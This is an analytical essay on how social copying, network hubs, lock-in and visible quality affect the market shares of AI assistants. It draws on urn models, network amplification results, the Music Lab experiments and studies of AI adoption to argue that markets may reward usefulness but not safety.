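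Evans and Giometto found that the formula breaks down when new products are rare, specifically when *N*μ is below about 0.15ℓ. For a top 10, that means fewer than 1.5 new products per round. There are then often fewer products than places on the list, so a new product gets a place as soon as one person tries it and usually loses it in the next round. Turnover is then *N*μ, however long the list is. With 1,000 people and one new product every two rounds, a top 10 gets 0.5 new entries per round, whereas the formula, ℓ√μ, gives 0.22. This could matter for AI assistants, since most people choose from a handful of brands.

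Evans and Giometto also found that the formula fails when people switch one at a time, which is closer to how people change assistants. They simulated at most 506 people in this version, so their finding may not conflict with the proof by Eriksson and colleagues, which is about a limit.

### Drift is far too slow for a billion users

The model has a serious problem with time. With no innovation, the equation for *H* can be rewritten in terms of 1 − *H*, the probability that two randomly drawn people use different products:

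1 − *H*(next round) = (1 − 1/*N*) × (1 − *H*(this round))

Diversity therefore shrinks by a fraction 1/*N* per round on average, and halves in about 0.69*N* rounds. Halving takes 693 rounds for a thousand people, and about 1.9 million years for a billion people who all reconsider their choice every day.

Innovation speeds this up, but it also makes the final market less concentrated. The gap between *H* and its equilibrium value shrinks by a fraction of about 1/*N* + 2μ per round, so closing most of it takes about 1/(1/*N* + 2μ) rounds, which is exactly *N* times the equilibrium value of *H*. With a billion people and an equilibrium *H* of 0.4, that is about 400 million rounds. The market can settle quickly only if it ends up with very many small products.

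Over a year of daily rounds, an assistant with a 50% share of a billion users would also typically gain or lose only about 0.03 percentage points. Luck among people who copy each other evenly could not explain a ten-point drop.

Copying might still work much faster if a few hubs shaped the choices of very many users, because far fewer independent choices would then decide the outcome. Copying might also have set the market shares years earlier, when the market was small.

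### Copying in a growing market

The Pólya urn models copying in a growing market. An urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. Each ball stands for a user and each colour for a product, so every newcomer copies a random earlier user and then never switches.

The first newcomer picks red or black with equal probability. If the first picks red, the urn then contains two red balls and one black, so the second newcomer picks red with probability 2/3. The chance that both pick red is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3, and the chance that both pick black is the same. That leaves a 1/3 chance of one of each, so all three results are equally likely, whereas two coin tosses would give one of each half the time.

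Every split is equally likely after any number of newcomers. Suppose that *n* people have joined and *k* of them picked red. Any particular order of these choices has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!, because changing the order only rearranges the numbers being multiplied. There are *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such orders, so the total probability is 1/(*n* + 1) for every value of *k*. After 100 newcomers, a 50–50 split is as likely as 100–0.

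As more people join, the shares settle at a limit that is itself random. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, remarks that people outside probability theory often need this explained at length. If we filled a thousand urns, red's share would settle at a different value in each, and these values would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The leading colour would end up with at least three quarters of the balls in half the urns, and at least nine tenths in a fifth of them. Someone who had seen only one urn, with red at 80% for years, could easily conclude that red was better.

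Nearly all the random change in market shares happens early. If a product has a share *p* when the market has *n* users, its final share will on average be *p*, with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1)). For a product with 70% of the first 1,000 users, this is about 1.4 percentage points, so its final share will almost certainly be between 65% and 75%, even if a billion people join later. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) similarly describes very young markets as intrinsically random, with predictable behaviour expected only when the initial market is large.

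The urn model therefore avoids the time problem, since the first thousand users can determine the market shares among a billion. But it also keeps the ranking from changing. *A Simple Generative Model of Collective Online Behaviour* (2013) compared several models with data on the popularity of apps. When simulated users copied all past choices, the order of the top ten never changed. When they copied only recent choices, turnover was closer to that in the real data. People choosing an AI assistant probably also pay more attention to what others use now than to what others used two years ago.

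### The way people copy also matters

In the Pólya urn model, a product with twice as many users as another is twice as likely to attract the next user. Small departures from this rule can change the outcome. Pemantle describes a model of growing nerve cells in which the chance that a cell grows next is proportional to its length to the power α. If α is 1, the cells' relative lengths settle at random values, as in the urn. If α is greater than 1, a single cell eventually does all the growing, and if α is less than 1, the cells end up equally long. By the same mathematics, a market of equally good products can end in a lasting random split, a monopoly or equal shares, depending on how strongly newcomers favour the leader.

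Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, gives an example with customers. Each newcomer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers which of two products they use. The newcomer then follows the majority with probability *q* and goes against it otherwise. If *q* is below 5/6, the market tends towards equal shares, whoever was ahead at first. If *q* is higher, an even split is unstable, and the leader's share settles at:

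½ × (1 + √((6*q* − 5)/(2*q* − 1)))

For example, the market ends up evenly split when *q* is 0.8, but splits about 85–15 when *q* is 0.9. Early luck decides which product gets the 85%. People usually follow the majority in both cases, so knowing that customers copy one another isn't enough to predict whether one product will dominate.

### When adoption makes a product better

In all these models the popular product is no better than the others. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. He had set out the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Two types of buyer, R and S, arrive in random order, and each picks whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment. R buyers naturally prefer technology A and S buyers prefer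 B, but both also gain from earlier adoptions. With *n*A and *n*B as the numbers of earlier adopters, the values might be:

| Buyer | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + 0.1 × *n*A | 6 + 0.1 × *n*B |
| S | 6 + 0.1 × *n*A | 10 + 0.1 × *n*B |

At first every R buyer picks A and every S buyer picks B, so A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a running tally of coin tosses. But once A is more than 40 buyers ahead, it is worth more than B even to S buyers. Everyone who arrives after that picks A, and the market is locked in. The same happens with B if it gets more than 40 ahead. One of them is certain to get that far ahead eventually, in this example after an average of 1,681 buyers.

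A and B are equally likely to win here, because the two types of buyer have equally strong preferences. If R buyers preferred A by only 2 points instead of 4, B could win them over with a lead of just over 20, and A's chance of winning would drop to about one in three. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences could therefore calculate the odds but not predict which technology would win.

The winner can also be the worse technology in the long run. Suppose all buyers are alike, technology A is worth 10 plus 0.01 for each adopter, and technology B is worth 9 plus 0.03 for each adopter. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and every later buyer picks A too. After 100 buyers, A is worth 11, but B would have been worth 12 if they had all picked it. Arthur also argued that small taxes or subsidies cannot undo lock-in, because the gap between the two technologies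 widens with every adoption.

Arthur's buyers know exactly what each technology is worth to them when they choose, so his kind of lock-in does not depend on ignorance. Two products can share a market indefinitely in the Pólya urn model, but in Arthur's basic model one eventually gets all the new buyers. If several assistants keep attracting large numbers of new users for years, that is evidence against lock-in as strong as in his basic model. Weaker network effects would still be possible, because two technologies can share the market if the gains from adoption level off, as Arthur noted.

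Critics of the idea of lock-in have asked how often it does harm. According to a discussion on the legal website FindLaw, the term matters only when people are stuck with something worse than an available alternative. Buyers who are dissatisfied with an ordinary quality can point to a better product, but users locked in to an unsafe assistant might have no complaint, because they cannot judge its safety.

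## Does it matter who copies whom?

In the neutral copying model, each person is equally likely to copy any other. Real people mostly copy friends, colleagues and a few sources that reach millions, such as a newspaper or the settings on a new phone. Any source that shapes the choices of very many users is a hub. A hierarchical network has a few hubs, while most of its members have few connections.

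### The same model on four networks

Ormerod and colleagues ran the neutral copying model on four networks of about 475 people to see what difference hubs make. Each person started with a different product and could then copy only people they were connected to.

The least hierarchical network was a 22-by-22 grid in which each person could copy only the people directly in front, behind and on either side. In the fully connected network, 475 people could all copy one another, much as in the basic model. The "metafunnel" had one person at the centre and three separate branches, each with an inner layer of 5 people, a middle layer of 25 and an outer layer of 125. People could copy anyone in the layers next to theirs. The "superstar", which Ormerod and colleagues rank as the most hierarchical, had one central person connected to all 480 others. Those others formed 20 groups of 24, each with a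 leader, and ordinary members could copy only their group's leader and the central person.

For each network and each of six innovation rates, they ran 500 simulations of 2,000 rounds and counted how often people chose the most popular product. Dividing these counts by the number of people times 2,000 gives that product's share of all choices in a run:

| Innovation rate (μ) | Grid | Fully connected | Metafunnel | Superstar |
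|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57% | 77% | 54% | 99% |
| 0.0025 | 14% | 21% | 18% | 42% |
| 0.005 | 6.3% | 9.9% | 9.3% | 26% |
| 0.0075 | 3.9% | 6.1% | 6.0% | 18% |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% | 15% |
| 0.05 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

These shares cover whole runs, so they understate how dominant a product could be at its peak. With an innovation rate of 0.0025, the superstar network averaged only 1.65 products with five or more users per round, compared with 9 in the fully connected network and nearly 14 in the grid. At any moment, then, one or two products in the superstar had almost all the users, whom they later lost to other products.

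Ormerod and colleagues write that the top product's count in the superstar network is typically ten times as high as in the other networks, but only one of the 18 possible comparisons in their figures reaches tenfold. That comparison is with the grid at the highest innovation rate. Compared with the fully connected network, the superstar's top count was 1.3 times as high with no innovation, twice as high at an innovation rate of 0.0025 and seven times as high at 0.05.

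They also conclude that more hierarchical networks generally give more unequal outcomes. The superstar network fits this at every innovation rate, but the metafunnel fits only at some. With no innovation, the metafunnel's top product did worse than the top product in any other network, and it did better than the fully connected network's only at the two highest innovation rates. This is probably because the three branches meet at a single person, so people in each branch can stick to their own favourite for a long time. The metafunnel is also an odd example of hierarchy, because the person at its centre has only 15 connections, fewer than anyone else, while the 75 people in the middle layers have 130 each. It fits the conclusion better on another measure, the number of products with five or more users, which was lower than in the fully connected network whenever there was any innovation.

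Products generally died sooner in the more hierarchical networks, even though the winners there grew larger. Ormerod and colleagues also report that the 100 most popular products in a run were rarely among the 100 that lasted longest, but the overlap they published is close to what chance would produce. In the fully connected network at μ = 0.0025, the two lists shared 3.55 products on average. About 2,849 products appear in such a run, so two lists of 100 drawn from them at random would share 100 × 100 / 2,849, or about 3.5. At μ = 0.01, the published overlap and the overlap expected by chance are both 1.00. The other networks are nearly as close to chance. Popularity and long life should go together in this model, because a product with many users is hard to wipe out and a product that lasts collects more choices. The published overlap therefore probably comes from a mistake in matching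 the lists, and it would be unwise to conclude from it that popular products are short-lived.

The superstar network is an extreme design. *Do the Attributes of Products Matter for Success in Social Network Markets?* (Ormerod, Tarbush and Bentley, 2012) repeated the exercise on more realistic networks. With μ at 0.005, the top product took about 10% of all choices when connections were random. It took 6% to 8% in "small-world" networks, where people form a circle with a few shortcuts across it, and 13% to 14% in "scale-free" networks, where newcomers prefer to connect to people who already have many connections. Compared with random connections, the hubs in scale-free networks raised the top product's share by about a third, while the superstar more than doubled it. All these networks stayed fixed during a run, although real people make and drop connections.

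### How one person can decide a market

When nobody innovates, we can calculate how much a hub matters by giving each person a weight equal to their number of connections. Someone with 24 connections copies each of those people with probability 1/24, so weight times probability is 1 for every connection. The expected total weight of a product's users in the next round is therefore the number of connections that lead to its current users, which equals their total weight now.

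A product's share of the total weight thus stays the same on average, as its market share did in the basic model. One product eventually takes the whole market, so each product's chance of winning equals its starting share of the weight. In *Evolutionary dynamics on degree-heterogeneous graphs*, Antal, Redner and Sood derive this result for a new product that starts with one user. Its chance of taking over is that user's number of connections divided by the sum of everyone's connections.

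In Ormerod and colleagues' superstar network, the central person has 480 of the 1,880 connections, counting each connection from both ends. A product that starts with the central person wins about 26% of the time, while an equally good product that starts with an ordinary member, who has two connections, wins about 0.1% of the time.

Hubs also make luck work faster. According to Antal and colleagues, a network of *N* people with unequal connections behaves roughly like an evenly mixed population of a smaller size:

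*N*eff = *N* × (average number of connections)² / (average of the squared number of connections)

For the superstar this comes to about 14 people instead of 481. This figure is only a rough guide, because the formula assumes that how many connections a person has is unrelated to how many their contacts have, which isn't true of the superstar.

People with very many connections, or hubs, could make change much faster than in the basic model, where luck would need 1.9 million years to halve the diversity among a billion people who choose again every day. Suppose that the number of people with *k* connections falls in proportion to 1/*k*^ν. When ν is between 2 and 3, the effective population, *N*eff, grows only as *N* to the power (2ν − 4)/(ν − 1). If ν is 2.5, a billion people behave like about a million, and halving the diversity takes about 1,900 years. If ν is 2.1, they behave like about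 40 people, and it takes a month. These figures ignore constant factors, but they show that, depending on the largest hubs, copying among a billion users could be far too slow to matter or fast enough to reshuffle the market within a year.

### What hubs do for a product that is visibly better

So far no product has been better than another. *On the fixation probability of superstars* (Díaz, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) re-examines a widely cited 2005 paper by Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak on how an advantage spreads through a network. The 2005 paper is about genetic mutations, but its model also works for products. At each step, one person passes their product on to a random neighbour, who gives up their old one. A user of the better product is *r* times as likely as anyone else to be the one passing a product on. Here *r* is 1 + *s*, where *s* is the product's visible advantage, the proportion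 by which its noticeable quality raises its chance of being copied.

In a large, evenly mixed population, a better product that starts with one user takes over with probability 1 − 1/*r*. With a 10% advantage (*r* = 1.1), that probability is only 9%, because most new products disappear before their quality can make much difference. In a star, where one hub is connected to everyone and the others are connected only to the hub, the probability is 1 − 1/*r*², or 17%. Products can spread only through the hub, so quality counts twice, once when an ordinary user passes the product to the hub and again when the hub passes it on.

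The 2005 paper extended this to a "superstar" network, in which products travel along a chain of people before they reach the hub. Each extra step gives quality another chance to affect which product spreads. The paper gave the probability of success as 1 − 1/*r*^*k*, where *k* grows with the length of the chain. A product with even a tiny advantage would then be almost certain to win in a large enough network with long enough chains.

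Together with the neutral simulations, this suggests that hubs increase the advantage of better products when people can see quality, and otherwise increase the effect of luck. Ormerod and colleagues similarly conclude that choices spread faster and more widely in hierarchical networks whether or not people can tell products apart. For AI assistants, this pattern would mean that hubs help the most useful assistant win but don't favor safer ones.

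The rule needs correcting, partly because the two networks called superstars are less alike than their shared name suggests. Products travel one way around the 2005 superstar, through the chains and the hub, whereas the superstar in the simulations by Ormerod and colleagues has no chains, and copying runs both ways along every connection.

The 2005 formula was also wrong. Díaz and colleagues proved that when *k* is 5, the probability of success cannot exceed 1 − (*r* + 1)/(2*r*⁵ + *r* + 1), which is below the formula's value for any *r* of at least 1.42. In their simulations with about 40,000 people, a product with a 10% advantage won 42% of the time when *k* was 12, compared with 68% under the formula.

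They still thought the general idea was right, and Jamieson-Lane and Hauert (2013) proved it in *Fixation probabilities on superstars, revisited and revised*. The original proof had overlooked that people in a chain tend to pass the product to someone who already got it from them, which wastes the attempt. With this corrected, longer chains still bring the probability of success as close to 1 as one likes, but more slowly than the original proof claimed. For a product with *r* = 2 in a superstar of about 25 million people, the probability is between 98.5% and 99.5%, compared with about 50% in an evenly mixed population. Winning also takes longer, and according to EvoLudo's *Evolutionary graph theory*, the average time to take over grows without limit as the amplification gets stronger.

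### Pushing a product and looking around for one

The order of events is a bigger problem for the neat rule. In the 2005 model, a user pushes a product onto a neighbour. More often, someone choosing an AI assistant first becomes dissatisfied with the old one, or their subscription runs out, and then they look at what others use. Tkadlec, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2020) studied this second order in *Limits on amplifiers of natural selection under death-Birth updating*. In their model, a random person drops their product and then copies a neighbour's, with better products more likely to be copied.

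This change removes the star's advantage. Suppose one ordinary member of a star of 1,000 people tries a product with a 10% visible advantage. When the hub next reconsiders, it has 999 people to copy, so it has about a 0.11% chance of picking this product. The person who tried it may well have dropped it by then. But if the hub happens to start with a product, everyone else who reconsiders will copy it, however bad it is, until the hub switches.

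Jamieson-Lane and Hauert expect the 2005 superstar to do just as badly under this rule. They conjecture that a single new product's chance of success is about *r*²/*N*. For *r* = 2 and 25 million people, that is about one in six million, compared with at least 98.5% under pushing in the same network.

Tkadlec and colleagues proved that when people drop a product and then copy, no network can raise the probability of success above 1 − 1/(*r* + 1). This limit leaves room for a good deal of amplification when the advantage is small, but hardly any when it is large. At *r* = 1.1 the limit is 52%, compared with 9% in an evenly mixed population, while at *r* = 10 it is 91%, compared with 90%.

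*Amplifiers of selection for the Moran process* (2024) identifies a class of specially designed networks that help products with an advantage below 20%, whether people push products on others or drop a product and then look around for another. Most random networks, however, help only in the first case. Hindersin and Traulsen (2015), in *Most Undirected Random Graphs Are Amplifiers of Selection for Birth-Death Dynamics*, found that almost all the ones they examined helped better products when people pushed them but held them back when people looked around.

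Antal and colleagues explain why unequal connections hurt a better product in the second case. Its chance of success is proportional to its first user's number of connections, and most people have few. Averaged over everyone, the chance is only *N*eff/*N* times what it would be in an evenly connected network. The product's advantage also has to be well above 1/*N*eff to outweigh luck. If hubs make a billion users behave like 40, a product that is visibly 1% better has hardly any edge over its rivals. In an evenly mixed population of a billion, the same advantage would easily outweigh luck once the product had a few thousand users.

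Real users sometimes recommend assistants to friends without being asked and sometimes look around before choosing one. Tkadlec and colleagues found that certain networks can still amplify small advantages when up to half of all changes start with someone dropping a product. But when people look around before they choose, hubs usually increase the role of luck, even if quality is visible. An exception would be a hub that compares products before choosing, as a large employer can by testing several assistants, because everyone who copies it benefits from the comparison. None of these models includes such a hub, since their hubs copy at random like everyone else.

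### Likely hubs for AI assistants

A phone's default assistant is a hub that copies nobody, because the phone's maker chooses it. If 10% of a billion users accept the default, changing it can move 100 million people at once. That would shift ten percentage points of market share, far more than chance would shift in a year in the basic model.

App-store charts, by contrast, depend on what everyone downloads. They show each user the whole market, which makes it more like the fully connected network. But a chart also puts the leaders at the top, where people see them first. If the leader therefore attracts a larger share of newcomers than its share of existing users, copying can, as in the urn models, end in a monopoly instead of a lasting random split.

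News reports can also reach almost everyone. They probably cover mostly new or dramatic events. This could help a new assistant, but it could also alert users to a data leak they would never have discovered themselves.

Researchers have studied employers more closely than the other hubs. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. Most employers encouraged workers to use chatbots, and employers' encouragement and training increased use. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that workers in some American firms use AI on their own although the firm has not adopted it, while other firms have adopted AI but their workers do not use it.

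In 2026, Microsoft overrode its engineers' choices between two tools that carry out programming tasks from typed commands. It had been offering them Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Copilot CLI, made by GitHub, which Microsoft owns. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) reports that soon after April 29, the company announced internally that it would end most engineers' Claude Code licences in about a month and told them to move to Copilot CLI. The paper, written by three Microsoft employees, ends its analysis at April 29 because forced moves would have looked like free choices. Ordinary market-share figures don't exclude forced moves, so a count of users that summer would have shown Copilot CLI gaining on Claude Code even if no engineer had come to prefer it.

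### Do people copy one another's use of AI?

Before the announcement, Murphy-Hill and colleagues had been studying who tried Copilot CLI for the first time. They compared engineers in the same week and division, and controlled for seniority and earlier use of AI tools. If more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had used the tool in the past two weeks, an engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than if none had, or about three times as high. The odds were 82% higher if the engineer's own manager had used it, and 54% higher if at least a quarter of the colleagues who exchanged code reviews with the engineer had.

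Use by managers (22% higher odds) and by people in the same part of the company (66% higher odds) was less strongly related to whether engineers kept using the tool. This would be expected if people try a tool because others use it, then decide from their own experience whether to keep using it. Users can judge from experience whether a tool is useful, but they can't learn much about its safety that way.

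Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate influence from similarity. Engineers under the same senior manager often do similar work, so a tool that suits one may suit the others. The comparison also left out engineers who had access to Claude Code, so it measured whether people tried one tool rather than which of two they preferred.

Experiments can establish cause more clearly. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child. One participant in a hundred received either the subscription or money, depending on their answer, which gave parents a reason to answer truthfully. Parents gave a price for each of four situations, in which 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI. The average price was more than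 60% higher when 80% of other teenagers used AI than when 20% did, a rise of about $1.83 for every ten percentage points.

All the parents in the main experiment read that AI helps students with writing and language tasks. About half also read about a risk, that students with unrestricted access to AI later scored nearly 20% lower in quantitative reasoning when tested without it. After reading this, they thought on average that AI harmed these skills, while the other parents still thought it helped. More of them wished that no students used AI (57% against 44%), but they were willing to pay about the same as the others for their own child's subscription. In a second experiment, which did not mention the benefits, the warning reduced demand somewhat more than in the main experiment.

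These parents believed the warning and most still wanted the product, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that better information about safety will move the market. But many gave a particular reason for letting their child use AI, which was to avoid falling behind. In a later experiment, parents who learned that 80% of teenagers used AI did not rate its quality significantly higher than parents who learned that 40% did. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore attribute the effect to social pressure rather than learning from others.

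Fear of falling behind gives parents a reason to buy some AI assistant, but it doesn't obviously favour one brand, since a child with Claude can keep up with classmates who use ChatGPT. The warning was also about AI in general, so parents could not escape the risk by choosing a safer assistant. A warning about one brand might have a larger effect, because a child whose parents heeded it would lose much less.

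Companies also respond to what others do. UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?* describes an experiment with 3,300 firms in 12 European Union countries. Firms that learned how many similar firms had invested in AI planned to put 10.13% of their own investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for the other firms. The effect came mainly from firms that had most underestimated AI investment by their domestic competitors, and news about foreign firms made no apparent difference. Employers may therefore influence each other as well as their staff, mostly within national borders. But like the experiment with parents, this one was about whether to use AI at all.

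Nobody appears to have measured the network through which people choose between ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) used nearly the right method inside companies. It identified each worker's closest colleagues from emails, meetings and jointly written documents, and compared workers by how many of those colleagues had Microsoft's Copilot. Even in the half of the sample with more such colleagues, on average only 37% of a worker's close colleagues had it, which may have been too few to reveal any effect on teams. A study of brand choice would have to follow people from before they picked an assistant, and record separately what their friends used, what their employer provided and which assistant was the default on their phone.

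## When people can notice quality, does the better product win?

In the neutral copying model, a product's share stays the same on average from one round to the next. This changes as soon as people notice a difference in quality, however slight. Suppose they are 1 + *s* times as likely to copy a user of product A as a user of any other product, where *s* is A's visible advantage. If A's share is *p*, its users count for (1 + *s*) × *p* in the next round and everyone else counts for 1 − *p*. These weights add up to 1 + *s* × *p*, so A's expected share becomes:

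*p*(next round) = (1 + *s*) × *p* / (1 + *s* × *p*)

The odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), are easier to follow because they grow by a factor of 1 + *s* every round. With *s* at 1%, they double in about 70 rounds. A product with 1% of the market reaches 50% after about 460 rounds and 99% after about 460 more.

Nobody knows how long a round lasts for AI assistants. If people reconsider their choice once a month, a 1% advantage takes almost six years to double the odds, while a 10% advantage takes about seven months. An assistant is unlikely to keep the same advantage over its rivals for six years.

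### A small advantage against luck

Suppose A and its rival each have half the market, and A's advantage is 1%. A gains about 0.25 percentage points per round from its quality. Luck typically moves its share by 1.6 points per round among a thousand people, but by 0.0016 points among a billion. Even among a thousand people, quality matters more in the long run, because its effect always goes in the same direction while good and bad luck partly cancel. After 100 rounds, the advantage has added about 23 points, compared with a typical drift of about 15 from luck alone.

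New products are more likely to lose by chance because they have few users. In a standard approximation from genetics, A's chance of eventually taking over a very large market is 1 − *e*^(−2*sn*), where *s* is its advantage and *n* is the number of users it starts with. With a 1% advantage, its chance is 2% if it starts with one user, 86% with 100 and 99.8% with 300. With no advantage, a product with 300 users among a billion would have a chance of three in ten million.

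In a market that large, a visible advantage of 1% is nearly always enough to win eventually. Products of equal visible quality will roughly keep the shares they got through early luck, unless a few hubs shape most people's choices.

### Two ways that safety can affect share

The advantage *s* includes only what people notice, so safety can raise or lower an assistant's share depending on what comes with it.

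Some changes make an assistant both safer and more useful. Suppose a company with 10% of the market reduces how often its assistant makes up facts, and users notice enough of the improvement to become 1% more likely to copy one another's use of it. The assistant then reaches half the market in about 220 rounds. But users reward the company only for fixing errors they would have caught, so it could have gained just as much by fixing only those.

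Unwanted refusals have the opposite effect. Suppose two assistants start with equal shares, and one refuses far more dangerous requests but also a few more harmless ones. If the extra refusals make people 2% less likely to copy its users, its share falls to 12% after 100 rounds. Suppose its maker then releases a better model for programmers, which makes people 3% more likely to copy its users. The two effects multiply to 0.98 × 1.03, or about 1.01, so its share starts to rise again, though its resistance to misuse has stayed the same throughout.

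### A map of how people choose

Whether people can see quality is a separate question from whether they copy each other. *Mapping collective behavior in the big-data era* (Bentley, O'Brien and Brock, 2014) maps behavior on two axes. The north–south axis is how clearly people can see the payoffs of their options, and the east–west axis is how much they rely on other people.

| | People decide alone (west) | People copy others (east) |
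|---|---|---|
| **Payoffs are clear (north)** | The best option wins quickly and stays on top | Good options spread from person to person, and the leaders change little |
| **Payoffs are unclear (south)** | People guess, and popularity is a lottery | A few options become hugely popular, and the leaders keep changing |

The neutral copying model belongs in the southeast. The map rests on an equation of the same form as the one in Zou's choice experiment. The probability that a person picks option *k* is:

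*P*(*k*) = *e*^(*b* × *U*(*k*)) / sum of *e*^(*b* × *U*(*j*)) over all options *j*

Here *b* measures how clear the payoffs are, and *U*(*k*) is the payoff of option *k*. The payoff can depend on how many of the person's peers chose *k*, and *J* measures how strong that dependence is. If *b* is zero, the person is equally likely to choose any option, however much the payoffs differ.

Clearer payoffs do not always help the better product. Suppose A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, *J* is 2, and 90% of people use B. Adding *J* times each product's share to its worth gives totals of 1.2 for A and 1.8 for B. If *b* is 5, people nearly always choose the higher total, so only 5% choose A in the next round, and its share settles at about 1%. If *b* is 1, people choose less precisely, and 35% pick A. That larger share makes A more attractive in the following round, and it ends up with about 94%. Bentley,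 O'Brien and Brock similarly warn that a market in the northeast can get stuck on a worse product when the pull of popularity is strong compared with the gain from switching.

AI assistants probably belong in the northeast for usefulness. People can see within a minute whether code runs, they choose among a handful of brands, and they are more likely to try a tool that their colleagues use. Safety is much further south because users cannot judge it. Users also cannot combine one assistant's safety with another's usefulness, so they choose mostly on the quality they can see. The market could therefore be quite good at selecting the most useful assistant without selecting for safety at all. If the leading assistants became about equally useful, people's choices would depend more on popularity and luck, but no more on safety.

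As Hopfensitz, Lorini and Moisan (2014) point out in *Conflicting goals and their impact on games*, the map is also limited to decisions and leaves out games, in which each person's payoff depends on what others do. Network effects make choosing a product such a game, yet the map would place them in the east alongside social influence.

### Eight worlds with the same songs

Real markets happen only once, so nobody can check whether a hit would have been a hit again. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) addressed this in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* with a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to, rate and download 48 unknown songs. Most of these people came from a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were each in one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier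 visitors to that world had downloaded each song. The worlds started out identical and developed separately. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among the people who saw no counts.

In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid, in a new random order for each person. In the second, they appeared in one column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds. In both experiments, download shares were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. A song's share also differed more from world to world than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and poor songs rarely became hits, but those in between could finish at almost any rank.

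The second Music Lab experiment made popularity easier to see but also gave popular songs better places on the page, so copying may not be the only cause of the difference between the experiments. *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence* (Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues, 2017) describes later work by Lerman and Hogg, who found that the order of a list can create as much inequality and unpredictability as in Music Lab, even when people can't see what others chose.

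### Do false leads last?

In 2008, Salganik and Watts tested how false information about popularity affects what people download. After a start-up period in two worlds, they reversed the ranking of 48 songs, so the most popular song moved to the bottom with the lowest download count and the least popular moved to the top with the highest. The false counts increased downloads of the weaker songs. But when van de Rijt reanalyzed the data in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), he found that the better songs were recovering. The reversal had swapped 24 pairs of songs and put the worse song ahead in 20 of them, and in all 20 its lead was shrinking. Among the second half of participants, the song that had been first before the swap beat the one that had been last by 99 downloads to 58 in one world. In the other it led by 75 to 74, effectively a tie, despite having been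 moved to the bottom of the list.

According to Van de Rijt, a false lead lasts only if the next person's chance of choosing the worse product is at least as high as that product's share of past choices. Suppose that 15% of people would choose the worse product on their own, but 95% of the early buyers happened to choose it. If later buyers give equal weight to their own taste and to the crowd, 55% of them choose it, halfway between 15% and 95%. Its overall share falls, which makes the next buyers less likely to choose it, and the share keeps falling towards 15%.

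People in experiments usually copy others too little to meet this condition. In Solomon Asch's studies from the 1950s, people had to say which of three lines matched another line. They repeated a wrong answer 37% of the time when everyone before them had given it, but only 9% of the time when one other person had answered correctly. Even a unanimous error would therefore disappear if such people answered one after another.

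Van de Rijt also reanalysed the original Music Lab data. In the first experiment, the correlation between a song's rank in a world and its rank in quality averaged about 0.63 for the first half of downloads and 0.78 for the second. Random samples from the independent group gave 0.79 for the second half, so the correlation was about as high as it could be. His description of the correction as nearly complete in both experiments fits the second one less well. There the average rose from 0.57 to 0.66, compared with 0.75 for the independent samples, and the correlation fell in one of the eight worlds.

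None of these studies ran long enough to show where the process ends, so van de Rijt ran a new experiment with 5,068 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The experiment used seven pairs of options, such as two wallpapers, two pieces of music or two environmental proposals. When people saw no popularity counts, 31% to 41% chose the less popular option in each pair. In the main condition, van de Rijt gave that option a false lead of about 93% to 7%. The first 100 people split roughly evenly, and later ones increasingly chose the better option. The better option won a majority in all seven cases, and the overall results were close to those of people who had seen no counts.

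In another condition, each of about 550 people saw only what two randomly chosen predecessors had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer picked it for the newcomer too. In two of the seven cases, small majorities of the choices (54% and 55%) went to the worse option, and van de Rijt concludes that the market would have locked in on it. He therefore looks for the causes of a worse option's lasting success mainly in obstacles that keep people from trying the alternatives. For AI assistants, this would make a default setting more worrying than a published user count, since the default can keep people from ever opening a rival.

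The experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. Salganik and colleagues measured how much a song's share of downloads varied between worlds, while van de Rijt measured whether better songs ranked higher. The best song could rank first in every world and still have 15% of downloads in one and 40% in another. So even if a market ranks assistants correctly by usefulness, the leader's share may greatly exaggerate how much better it is.

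### Popularity affects what people try

Abeliuk and colleagues tested whether a website can keep the benefits of social influence without the arbitrary winners. Their 1,621 participants saw ten science news stories, opened one and could then recommend it. The experiment had 16 worlds of about 100 people each, with four worlds for each of four ways of presenting the stories. Two of these ways ranked stories by quality, which the experimenters estimated as the proportion of readers who recommended a story after opening it. The table gives the average share of the top story and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all shares are equal and approaches 1 as they become more unequal.

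| Order of stories | Popularity shown? | Top story's share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By popularity | Yes | 50% | 0.57 |
| By quality | Yes | 35% | 0.52 |
| By quality | No | 27% | 0.45 |
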